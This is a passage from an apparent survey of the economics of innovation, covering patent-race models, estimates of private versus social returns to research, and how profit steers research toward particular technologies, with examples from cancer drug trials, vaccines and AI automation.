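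Each firm ignores its rivals' losses, which is the business stealing described earlier. If developing more advanced technology also raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin every firm, as in the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm also ignores its rivals' share of the damage. Firms ignore customers' gains too, which slows them down. But for this to offset the effect of ignoring rivals, the invention's value to society would have to be about nine times the prize with five firms, and three times the prize with two. A single firm has no rivals to ignore, so any benefit it cannot collect makes it too slow.

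Economists disagreed about how each firm responds to more competition. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning, so each invests less, although the discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research year by year and stop when someone wins. An extra rival then leads each firm to spend more per year, because staying in a more crowded race is worth less, so the firm gains more by winning immediately. In both models, if the prize equals the invention's value to society, each firm spends more than a social planner running the same number of laboratories would choose.

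*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also considered the case where the firm that spends the most on research is certain to finish first. Only one firm can then profit from trying. If others are free to enter, that firm has to spend so much that no rival could gain by outspending it. The threat of a rival can therefore lead a single firm to spend too much on finishing early, so the number of laboratories isn't enough to tell whether an industry is racing.

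### Leaders and followers

In Loury's model, a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday, so no one can be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets firms learn from experience. Two firms compete for a patent that would be profitable for either to pursue alone, but both should expect to lose money if they both stay in the race until the end. One firm starts slightly before the other, and neither can speed up.

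If both firms continue, the leader will be the first to have enough experience to profit from staying in the race even against a rival. At that point, the follower will still expect a loss and will have to leave. The follower can foresee this, so it does better to leave at once and save the money. A tiny lead is therefore enough to end the race, even if the follower has almost as good a chance of winning as the leader.

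Competition returns if the follower has a way to overtake the leader. In one version of the model, firms need a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. The follower may stay in the race because it could make that discovery first and take the lead. In another version, firms see each other's spending only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As this delay shrinks to zero, a tiny lead is again enough to decide the race.

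Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied longer races in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, firms have to complete a series of steps, and luck affects how quickly they complete each one. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. Duplicated research is therefore the greatest concern for society when competitors are close together.

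A lasting cost advantage has a similar effect on the timing of inventions. If one firm in Barzel's race could make the invention for 50 while everyone else needed 100, it could wait until just before the benefit reached 2. The best date for both the firm and society is when the benefit reaches 2.5, only about seven years later. The firm also keeps a profit of about 50, whereas competition between equal firms would have left none. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, used the possibility of avoiding such waste to explain why many fields of law still give ownership to whoever comes first.

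### Staking a claim early

Barzel had suggested in a footnote that a government could prevent a rush by granting or auctioning the exclusive right to an invention before anyone worked on it. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, replied that patents already did this, and better than auctions would, because the people who look for new possibilities also define and develop them. He called each possibility a prospect, by analogy with mining in the American West. A prospector who found traces of ore on public land could claim the exclusive right to dig there without showing that a mine would be profitable. Similarly, an inventor can patent a battery that produces very little current, or a copying process whose copies no one can read, and the patent will also cover much better versions.

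Inventors often seek patents on important inventions at this early stage. By Kitch's dates, someone could have patented an automatic transmission in 1904, but the first commercial product appeared only in 1937. For xerography, the dates were 1937 and 1950. Granting patents so early would make little sense if they were only rewards for finished inventions. Kitch thought their main purpose was to put one owner in charge of the remaining work.

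Kitch expected this to reduce duplicated research. Fishing boats can see one another, but a firm can explore a technology in secret and fail without anyone knowing, so the next firm may repeat the failure. With a patent, other researchers have to deal with the owner, who can divide up the work and pass on the results. He also expected owners to spend more on improving an invention and on teaching customers how to use it if competitors could not copy the results.

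Kitch thought patents would also reduce the speculation that Hirshleifer described. If Whitney had charged a royalty close to what his gin saved its users, the price of cotton would hardly have changed, so speculators would have had little to bet on.

The main objection is that firms will race for the broad patent instead. Abramowicz credits this objection to Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith, who published it in 1980. If the patent is worth 100, ten firms can still spend 10 each trying to make the first discovery. They may waste less on later improvements, but they have already spent what they would save. Mark Grady and Jay Alexander therefore wanted to weigh the waste a patent prevents in later improvements against the waste it causes by hurrying the first discovery.

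Duffy (2004) argued in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* that the race to patent earlier is partly good. A firm that patents sooner also loses its patent sooner, so the public can use the invention freely sooner. Firms then compete partly by giving up years of future monopoly, which benefits customers, instead of only by spending more on research.

Robert Merges and Richard Nelson objected to single ownership itself. They doubted that one firm would develop a technology as energetically or imaginatively as several competitors, and they thought rapid progress justified the waste of a race.

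A sole owner may also wait too long. In Barzel's example, racing firms that can keep 40 percent of the benefit invent at the right time. A firm that owns the opportunity forever has no rivals, so it waits until its 40 percent share reaches 5 a year. The total benefit is by then 12.5 a year, and the invention comes about 30 years too late. Whether early ownership improves on a race therefore depends mostly on how much of the benefit goes to other people. The owner's waiting helps society if the owner keeps nearly all of the benefit, but it harms other people if they receive most of it.

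Later work has not settled how strong early rights should be. Hopenhayn and Squintani modelled firms that make a breakthrough in secret and then choose between patenting it at once and improving it first. A firm may patent too early, for fear that a rival will patent first, or too late. Fitting the model to the seed-breeding industry, they found that weaker patents could raise welfare by 46 percent, because firms would wait longer and patent better seeds. Golden (2025) considers a race with a minor and a major invention, and asks whether making the minor one easy to patent blocks the major one or draws researchers away from it.

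### Growth that can be too slow or too fast

In most of these models, the race ends when someone wins, but in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, the race continues forever. Each successful firm makes a better product, takes the market from the previous leader and earns a monopoly profit until another firm replaces it. Economic growth comes from these improvements.

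A new leader's profit can be much larger than the yearly gain to society from its improvement, because part of that profit is taken from the previous leader. But the profit ends when the next firm takes over, while the improvement lasts because later products build on it.

Suppose a new leader earns 30 a year and has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its position is worth 30/(0.05 + 0.10), or 200. A firm would therefore spend 150 to develop an improvement that gives society an extra 5 a year forever, even though that is worth only 100 to society. No firm would spend 250 on an improvement that gives society an extra 20 a year forever, which is worth 400.

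Growth can therefore be faster or slower than is best. Aghion and Howitt found that excessive growth was more likely when each improvement was small and firms had a lot of monopoly power. Firms also invest less now if they expect a lot of research later, because they would have less time to profit. The theory alone doesn't show which error is more common, but Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) estimated in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* that knowledge spillovers among American companies outweigh business stealing.

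## 1977–2025: Measuring the gap between private and social returns

To find out whether markets usually produce too little research or too much, economists compare the private rate of return on research with the social rate. If a firm spends 100 on research and gains 20 a year from then on, its private rate of return is 20 percent. If everyone together gains 50 a year, the social rate is 50 percent.

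### Adding up the gains from single inventions

The most direct method is to compare what one invention cost with what people gained from it. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) describes how Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in 1958. Griliches added up several decades of research costs, compared them with the value of the extra corn, and found that each dollar of research returned at least $7.

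Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977), in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*, estimated both rates for 17 industrial innovations, most of them minor. They counted the inventor's profits, imitators' profits and the benefits to buyers. If a new machine saves its buyer $100 more than it costs to make, and the inventor sells it for $40 above that cost, the inventor gains $40 and the buyer $60. If imitators later push the margin down to $10, the buyer gains $90. The total gain is still $100 per machine, but the inventor's share shrinks.

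The median private return was about 25 percent. A summary by the Clinton White House gives a median social return of 56 percent, and 99 percent for a similar study in 1980.

These figures may be too high, because researchers rarely write case studies of failures. A firm that tries five projects and succeeds with one has to pay for all five. But case studies also leave out inventions such as electricity and the laser, whose uses are too varied to tally and whose returns may be the highest of all. Jones and Summers therefore consider it unclear whether the case-study figures are too high or too low.

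### A year without research

Jones and Summers avoid the choice of cases by applying the same method to the whole American economy. They imagine that the country stops all research for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. It saves the cost of a year's research, about 2.7 percent of national income. But it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, which leaves it about 1.8 percent poorer in each future year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36 percent of a year's income today:

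**Benefit per dollar of research = (g/r)/(x/y) = 0.36/0.027 = 13.3**

Here g is the growth in income per person, r is the interest rate and x/y is the share of income spent on research. The costs include failed and duplicated projects. Business stealing cancels out, because one firm's gain at another's expense doesn't raise national income.

The calculation credits research with all growth in income per person, and assumes that the growth comes at once and needs no other spending. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time:

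| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---:|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Net private investment in buildings and equipment also counts as a cost | $5.3 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker also counts as a cost | $4.0 |

They settle on about $5 as a cautious estimate. Counting better health and the quality improvements that price statistics miss would raise it, possibly to $10 or $20. The United States also benefits from foreign research, but the ratio is even higher when they repeat the calculation for all the G7 or OECD countries together.

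The hardest assumption to check is that growth would stop without this spending. Workers also find better methods on the job, and a Swedish ironworks became steadily more productive with no apparent investment. If half of all growth came about this way, even the lowest figure in the table would fall only to $2, so research would still be worth its cost.

A government deciding whether to fund more research needs to know the return on an extra dollar, which may be lower than the average because researchers may duplicate one another's work or may already have found the easiest ideas. Jones and Summers put the benefit of an extra dollar between $3.7 and $11.4, depending on how they assume past discoveries affect later ones, compared with the average of $13.3. In the least favourable case, doubling research would initially yield only 17 percent more innovation, but it would still be worthwhile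 because the additional discoveries would make later research easier.

### How much innovators keep

Jones and Summers estimate society's total gain but not who receives it. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates the innovators' share. Schumpeterian profits, which Nordhaus named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are profits from innovation above a normal return on investment and risk.

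In his model, an innovation lowers the cost of a product, and the innovator keeps a fraction α of the saving as profit. If the cost falls from 100 to 90 and α is 7 percent, the price falls to 90.70 and the innovator earns 0.70 per unit. Imitators, better products and expiring patents then erode the profit at a rate λ. At 20 percent a year, the 0.70 falls to about 0.26 after five years and 0.09 after ten. If productivity grows steadily at a rate h, new innovations keep replacing the lost profits, and the average margin settles at:

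**Extra profit margin = αh/(λ − h)**

Nordhaus could therefore infer α from the link between productivity and profits. If productivity growth rises from 1 to 2 percent a year, profit margins should rise by about 3 percentage points when innovators initially keep half of each saving, but by only 0.4 points when they keep 7 percent. Using official data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus found that margins rose only slightly when productivity grew faster. Most of his estimates of α were between 6 and 10 percent, and he took 7 percent as the central figure.

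Innovators' share of the total gain is lower than 7 percent because their profit fades while the benefit to society lasts. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3 percent a year and discounted future profits at 10 percent, so the lasting benefit is worth about 1/0.07, or 14.3 times its first-year value. The innovator's profit also shrinks by 20 percent a year, so it is worth 1/0.27, or 3.7 times its first-year value. Multiplying 7 percent by 3.7/14.3 gives 1.8 percent. Nordhaus, who does not print his formula for this step, arrived at 2.2 percent, with a range from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

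The main weakness is that he assumed the 20 percent rate at which profits erode. When he tried to estimate it from the same data, some results were negative, which would mean that profits grow as imitators arrive. He attributed this to the business cycle, since productivity and profits both rise in booms for reasons unrelated to innovation. Averaging over decades smooths out the cycle and gives an α of 9 to 10 percent, so the conclusion that innovators keep little does not depend on the assumed rate.

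The 2.2 percent figure leaves out the normal return that innovators earn on their research spending, so a firm that only recovers its costs plus ordinary interest has no Schumpeterian profit. The figure is also an average over different industries. Drug companies seem to keep much of the value of new medicines, whereas farmers and the makers of farm equipment have kept little of the gain from rapid progress. AI developers may not resemble either group.

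Nordhaus applied his estimate to the technology companies whose shares soared in the late 1990s. If the companies could keep most of the value they created, faster innovation might have added $5.8 trillion to their market value, close to the actual rise. If they kept 7 percent, it would have added about $410 billion.

### Separating spillovers from business stealing

Part of what firms earn from research may come at their rivals' expense, so a low share of the gains for innovators does not prove that firms do too little research. Bloom and colleagues designed their 2013 study to measure this part separately, using data on 705 listed American companies from the early 1980s to 2001.

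They measured closeness in technology by comparing the companies' patents, which the patent office sorts into 426 classes. If aₖ and bₖ are the shares of two companies' patents in class k, their closeness is:

**Closeness = Σaₖbₖ / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²)**

The result is 1 if the companies divide their patents among the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no classes in common. The same formula, applied to their shares of sales in each industry, measures their closeness in product markets.

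Suppose company A makes power tools, and half of its patents cover batteries and half cover motors. Company B patents only batteries but sells electric cars, so its closeness to A is 0.71 in technology and 0 in product markets. Company C also sells power tools but patents only plastics, so its closeness to A is 0 in technology and 1 in product markets. If B and C do more research, A may learn from B's without losing customers, and may lose customers because of C's without learning anything. For each company, Bloom and colleagues added up the accumulated research spending of all other companies twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in product markets. This let them estimate how each total affected a company's stock-market value, patents, productivity and own research.

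A correlation between B's research and A's productivity would not show that A learns from B, because a new discovery in battery chemistry at a university might lead B to do more research and also make A more productive. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits for research. The value of these credits to a company depends partly on where its researchers work, which they identified from the addresses of inventors on its patents. If B's state introduces a generous credit, B has a reason unrelated to chemistry to do more research. If A's researchers work elsewhere and A still becomes more productive, a spillover is the likelier explanation.

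When the research of technological neighbours was 10 percent larger, a company's market value was nearly 4 percent higher, and it produced almost 2 percent more from the same labour and equipment. When the research of product-market rivals was 10 percent larger, a company's market value was about 0.8 percent lower and its productivity hardly changed. One would expect this if rivals take a company's customers but don't make it less efficient. Bloom and colleagues estimated a social return to research of 55 percent and a private return of 21 percent.

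Lucking and colleagues repeated the study with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They estimated a social return of 57.7 percent and a private return of 13.6 percent. Splitting their calculation into its parts shows where the two returns come from:

| Yearly output gained per 100 of research | Private return | Social return |
|---|---:|---:|
| The company's own higher productivity | 3.5 | 3.5 |
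| Output taken from rivals | 10.1 | – |
| Higher productivity at companies with similar technology | – | 54.2 |
| **Total** | **13.6** | **57.7** |

About three-quarters of the private return comes from business stealing, so the companies seem to compete as the patent-race models describe. But spillovers are more than five times as large, and on balance the companies do too little research. The estimate of business stealing assumes that half of a rival's lost value comes from lower sales and half from lower prices. Even if all of it came from lower sales, the private return would be only about 24 percent.

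Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen wrote in their 2018 working paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to 4. They were comparing the original sample with the larger one, so the difference does not show a change over time. For the published version, they tracked the larger sample year by year and found that both returns were broadly stable. The social return was 64 percent in 1985 and 61 percent in 2015, while the private return rose from 15 to 18 percent, which would make the ratio slightly lower in 2015.

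They did find a change in how a company's research spending related to that of its product-market rivals. Before 1995, there was no clear relationship. Afterwards, companies whose rivals did more research also tended to do more themselves, and the link grew stronger. This could be a sign of racing, although companies in the same market may also respond to the same opportunities.

When Lucking and colleagues used only the variation in research spending predicted by tax changes, the estimated effect of spillovers on market value fell by two-thirds, which suggests that investors' enthusiasm for a whole technology had inflated the earlier estimate. The estimated effect on productivity, which determines the social return, rose slightly. Both studies calculate returns as if all companies were equally large and equally connected, but Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies generate lower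 social returns because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use their results.

### Evidence from firms that close

Companies sometimes pay for knowledge that these methods count as a free spillover. *Quantifying Knowledge Spillovers Using Firm and Product Dynamics* (Adhami, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Arqué-Castells and Spulber in which accounting for such payments reduced the estimated gap between social and private returns from 40 to 30 percentage points. Patents are also an incomplete record of invention. Manufacturing produces about 10 percent of American output but 64 percent of patents, and no one patented the polio vaccine, the World Wide Web or Linux.

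Adhami instead used data on how often American firms close at each age. Inventors build on what earlier inventors discovered, so stronger spillovers make each generation of products a bigger improvement on the last. Older products then lose customers faster, and firms drop them sooner. A firm closes when it drops its last product.

Firms also close because of bad luck, such as a sudden fall in demand. Adhami distinguished bad luck from the steady loss of customers to better products by their effects on firms of different ages. Losing customers steadily raises the closure rate at every age. Bad luck mainly closes young firms, and the survivors are stronger, so older firms close at a lower rate. Firms that often add products also survive longer, but this has little effect until they have had time to add some. Adhami fitted a model to closures at ages 1 to 19 and estimated that spillovers raise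 the social return 16 percentage points above the private return.

In supermarket barcode data, sales fall for some time before a product disappears, mostly because people buy less of it rather than because its price collapses. This supports the idea that products fade gradually, but customers might abandon old products simply because they like novelty. Adhami responds that the estimated gap tends to be largest in industries where other accounts also point to strong spillovers.

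The 16 points are well below the 34-point gap in the 2013 study, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The form of demand that Adhami chose makes customers' gains from more variety exactly cancel out business stealing, so the model cannot be used to test which is larger.

### Dangerous and exceptional technologies

These studies use very different data, but all find that the social return exceeds the private return or that innovators keep little of the gain. For ordinary innovations, this is good evidence that markets produce too little research on average, but it is weaker evidence about any particular technology. For example, the economy-wide calculation includes electricity and computers but cannot separate their returns from those of better packaging.

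The studies also leave out most harm to outsiders. Mansfield and colleagues added up the gains of inventors, imitators and buyers, while Bloom and colleagues measured the output and value of companies. Jones and Summers used national income, which does not fall when a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill, unless they work or produce less. Ordinary harms may not change the conclusion. If a dollar of research brings $5 of benefits, it would have to cause more than $4 of harm before the average project stopped being worthwhile.

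The risk of catastrophe is harder to allow for, because data from years without one do not show how likely it was. In Jones and Summers's calculation, a year of research makes the country about 1.8 percent richer forever. A chance of about 1.8 percent that the same research would permanently destroy all income would cancel that gain. A technology that raised income by 10 percent would not be worth a 10 percent chance of losing all income. These thresholds would be lower if they counted lost lives as well as lost income.

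For a technology with such risks, a high measured return could therefore be misleading. Society gains 80 from the project described at the start if it is safe, but loses 70 if it is dangerous. If the disaster had not yet happened, an economist who added up the gains and losses of the developer, its customers and its competitors would report a social return of 80 in both cases.

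## 1998–2026: How profit steers which technologies are developed

Markets can misdirect research even when they provide enough of it. Firms choose projects whose results they expect to sell and protect, so what they develop depends on who can pay, how soon they can sell it and who owns the patents.

### Market size, prices and accumulated knowledge

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why firms develop technologies for some users rather than others. For example, design software makes skilled workers more productive, while a simpler assembly line does the same for unskilled workers. If the number of skilled workers grows, more people can use design software, so developing such software becomes more profitable. But the goods that skilled workers make also become more plentiful, which lowers their price and makes it less profitable to invent better ways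 of producing them.

The balance depends on how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If H/L is the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers, σ measures the ease of replacement, and existing technology stays the same, then:

**Relative profit from inventing for skilled workers ∝ (H/L) × (H/L)^(−1/σ)**

Here H/L is the effect of market size and (H/L)^(−1/σ) is the effect of prices. If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers doubles, the relative profit changes as follows:

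| | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of market size | × 2 | × 2 |
| Effect of prices | × 0.71 | × 0.25 |
| **Relative profit** | **× 1.41** | **× 0.5** |

When the elasticity of substitution between two groups of workers (σ) is above 1, research is directed towards technologies for the more plentiful group. Acemoglu used this to explain why American college graduates' wages pulled further ahead of other workers' in the 1980s, after the number of graduates had grown rapidly. The growth could have led firms to develop more technologies for graduates to use, which then raised demand for graduates. But computers might have helped graduates most even if their number had not grown.

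Medicines offer a cleaner test, because researchers do not control how many people reach the age at which they need a drug. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that when ageing made the potential market for a type of drug 1 percent larger, about 4 to 6 percent more new drugs entered it. How much patients can pay matters as well as how many there are. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* found that sponsors had little interest in running cancer trials in African countries.

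Accumulated knowledge can keep research on one path. A small improvement to an engine is worth more if millions of cars already use that engine, so firms improve the leading technology and its lead grows. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear reactors. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, private companies built on that work for power stations, and other designs fell behind.

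In a 2012 paper on energy, Acemoglu and three colleagues argued that governments could reverse dirty technology's lead with a temporary carbon tax and temporary subsidies for clean research. Once clean technology had caught up, firms would keep improving it without help. This approach works only if clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy.

### Why medicines with short trials attract more research

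Firms also prefer inventions they can sell soon, and Budish, Roin and Williams argued in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) that patents strengthen this preference. An American patent lasts 20 years from the application date, and drug companies almost always apply before they test a drug on patients, because otherwise a competitor might patent it first or leaked information might make it unpatentable. A drug that needs five years of trials therefore has about 15 years of protection left when it goes on sale, and one that needs 20 years has none.

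Society also loses by waiting for a drug, so some preference for short trials is reasonable. But a drug remains useful after its patent expires, so a delay reduces the firm's reward by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit to society. Budish and colleagues compared the years in which the firm has a monopoly with all the years in which the drug is useful, discounting both. If each year counts d times as much as the year before, the patent lasts T years and the drug takes t years to reach the market, then:

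**Protected share of the drug's useful life = 1 − d^(T − t)**

Managers who care too much about quick results reduce the share further. In the table, each year counts 5 percent less than the year before, and impatient managers subtract another 5 percent.

| Years from patent to first sale | Patient firm | Impatient firm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 64% | 45% |
| 5 | 54% | 31% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 15 | 23% | 10% |
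| 20 | 0% | 0% |

A vaccine that protected 20-year-old men from prostate cancer would be extremely valuable, but most of them would not develop the disease for decades, so a trial could outlast the patent. A drug that extended a dying patient's life from six months to eight would do much less good, but a company could test it quickly. Companies routinely pay more than $100 million for vouchers that shorten the American regulator's review by four to six months, according to the policy institute IFP.

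Budish and colleagues looked for this bias by matching cancer patients' survival rates with a register of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011. Trials usually have to show that a treatment helps patients live longer, so they take longer when patients already survive for many years. For example, a company funded a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

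The register contained nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, where about 10 percent of patients survived for five years. It contained just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where about 70 percent survived that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 groups of patients, defined by the type and stage of their cancer, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients hardly changed the pattern.

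Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers, where regulators accept blood-cell counts as evidence that a drug works. This substitute for survival, called a surrogate endpoint, lets researchers finish a trial sooner. Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number did not fall as survival rose. Where patients died quickly, so that a surrogate saved little time, blood cancers had no more trials than the others. This makes it unlikely that blood cancers had more trials just because they were easier to study.

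A social planner would also run more trials if they became shorter, so the blood-cancer test cannot show that companies are *too* impatient. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private research. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials but 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a recorded sponsor. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

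Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life patients lost because of long trials. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. If the others had improved as much, their five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In the data, raising the rate from 0 to 100 percent corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so the gap corresponds to 0.132 × 8.1, or 1.07 years per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, the total is about 890,000 years of life. Valued at $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with an uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion. Part of this loss would occur even if firms were as patient as society, because the estimate includes the benefit of getting any treatment sooner.

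*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation* disputes that companies sponsor fewer trials for cancers with longer survival, because they sponsor many for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, which patients often survive for a long time. But these cancers are common, so they offer large markets, and companies can still concentrate on patients with advanced disease. Budish and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it separates the stages of each cancer and adjusts for the number of patients.

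The estimates do not show how much of the bias against long projects comes from patents and how much from impatient managers. Williams warned in slides on the same research, *What inventions are we missing?* (2019), that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". Starting the patent when a drug goes on sale would remove only the part of the bias that patents cause. Subsidies for long projects would help whichever the cause.

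Surrogate endpoints would help too, but only if they predict what patients care about. The medical news site the limbic reports a study in which measuring tumour shrinkage instead of survival would have shortened trials by 19 months. The researchers thought this was too little time to justify the weaker evidence. Finding a reliable surrogate can take decades, and every company benefits from the result. The publicly funded Framingham Heart Study found that high blood pressure and cholesterol were major risk factors for heart disease, and companies later used both measures to test heart drugs.

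### Paying for vaccines in advance

Companies may prefer treatment to prevention even when both take equally long to test. Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder illustrate this with 100 people who would each pay 100 to be free of a disease. Ten of them are certain to catch it. The other 90 have a 10 percent chance, so they would pay only 10 for a vaccine. A company can sell the vaccine to the ten for 100 or to everyone for 10, and earns 1,000 either way. If it sells a cure instead, it can charge 100 to everyone who falls ill, on average 19 people, and earn 1,900. The cure is therefore more profitable, although the vaccine would spare people the illness and might also stop it from spreading.

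Vaccines for poor countries have an additional problem. A few governments and aid agencies buy most of the doses, and once a company has paid for the research and built a factory, these buyers can push the price down almost to the cost of production. A company that expects this will not invest. Kremer argued that donors should sign a binding contract, before the vaccine exists, to buy it at a good price if it meets certain standards.

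Donors pay for research grants even if the research fails, but they pay nothing under a purchase commitment until someone succeeds. Prizes also pay only for success, but a sponsor may have to pay for a product that meets the rules and that nobody wants, whereas under a purchase commitment the company earns money only when countries order doses.

Kremer had also suggested in 1998 that governments buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. Companies would first bid for the patent, which would reveal what they thought it was worth, and the government would usually pay the inventor more than that. Occasionally it would let the highest bidder buy the patent, so that companies had a reason to bid honestly.

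In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers received $7 a dose at first, in return for agreeing to supply more doses for at most $3.50. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccine also spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

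The pneumococcal vaccine case is better evidence that a commitment can speed up production than that it can produce a new invention. Rich countries already used a pneumococcal vaccine, and manufacturers had nearly finished the versions for poor countries. Amy Finkelstein found in 2004 that when American health policies made certain vaccines more profitable, companies began about 2.5 times as many trials for them but did not clearly increase earlier-stage research. A donor who wants a more distant technology also has to describe it in a contract before anyone knows what form it will take.

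### When too many owners can refuse

Governments can also reward research by granting more patents, but this may make later inventions harder to develop. Kitch had hoped that one patent owner would coordinate further work on a technology. In *Upstream Patents = Downstream Bottlenecks*, Heller and Eisenberg (1998) worried that a researcher might need permission from many owners. They argued that private ownership can prevent people from overusing a resource but can also lead them to use it too little, which Heller called the tragedy of the anticommons.

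Suppose a new test uses several patented genes, costs nothing to produce apart from patent fees, and sells 100 − P units at a price of P. An owner of all the patents would charge 50, sell 50 tests and earn 2,500. If four owners each set their own fee, each will charge 20, because each ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its fee. The test then costs 80, only 20 people buy it, and the owners together earn 1,600. Buyers and owners would both be better off if one firm held all the patents.

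Owners can avoid this by pooling their patents, and researchers may find ways around them. For *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen conducted 70 interviews with people at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. They found that patents on research tools had seldom stopped worthwhile projects. Researchers bought licences, used public alternatives, challenged patents in court, or ignored them. Genetic tests were an exception, because some patent owners restricted their use.

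A single owner can also hold back research. Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and charged for access to its data. Heidi Williams found that these genes later attracted 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than comparable genes in the public domain. But in a 2019 study of ordinary gene patents, she and Bhaven Sampat found no important effect on later research on average. The results may differ because a patent discloses the invention, whereas Celera restricted access to its data.

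Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found larger effects in other industries. When American courts cancelled a patent, later patents cited the invention about 50 percent more often on average. Most of the increase was in computing, electronics and medical instruments, and came from small firms building on large firms' inventions. Overlapping rights therefore seem to be a smaller problem in medicine than Heller and Eisenberg feared, but strong patents can block later work in some industries.

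### Automation and assistance

Acemoglu later applied the theory of directed technical change to AI, arguing that companies have too much reason to develop systems that replace workers and too little to develop tools that help workers. One reason is tax. He, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at about 25 to 34 percent in the 2010s, but equipment and software at only about 10 percent. An employer can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine, even if the machine uses more of society's resources.

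Wages can have the same effect. Suppose an employer pays a worker 20 an hour, the worker could produce 15 an hour in another job, and a machine can do the work for 18 an hour. The employer saves 2 an hour by buying the machine, but society loses 3, because it gives up 18 to free a worker who produces only 15 elsewhere. This is a loss of real resources, so it remains even if customers gain what displaced producers lose, as Pigou argued.

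In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu generalised the argument. Firms do too much research on a technology if it earns unusually high mark-ups or causes harm that they do not pay for, and the excess is larger if research responds strongly to profit. He combined estimates from earlier studies and concluded that the distortion could be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy. He called this evidence suggestive because it depends on rough estimates of the harms and mark-ups.

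Companies develop tools that assist workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer-support staff. The assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and by more for beginners. But an employer whose staff work faster may hire fewer of them, so officials who wanted to subsidise assistance and discourage automation would often struggle to tell the two apart.

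It is also hard to find out how AI companies divide their research. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and the rest on serving customers. The estimate does not separate research on safety or public uses from work on stronger models. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory has estimated that only about 2 percent of published AI research concerns safety, but companies keep much of their research secret, and the number of papers is a poor measure of what the research cost.

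### When regulators can choose a better path

Even if companies choose the wrong technology, a regulator may not know which one is better. Gans modelled two competing technologies, either of which might be harmful, and assumed that people could discover the harm only by using them.

Researchers crowd onto the leading technology even when neither technology is harmful, an effect Hopenhayn and Squintani had identified. Suppose success is worth 200 on the leading technology and 90 on the other. The chance of success on either is 30 percent with one researcher, 45 percent with two, 55 percent with three and 60 percent with four, and researchers on the same technology share the reward equally. If four researchers all choose the leading technology, each expects to earn 30, so none will move to the other to earn 27. But if one did, the leading technology would lose 10 in expected value and the other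 would gain 27, leaving society 17 better off.

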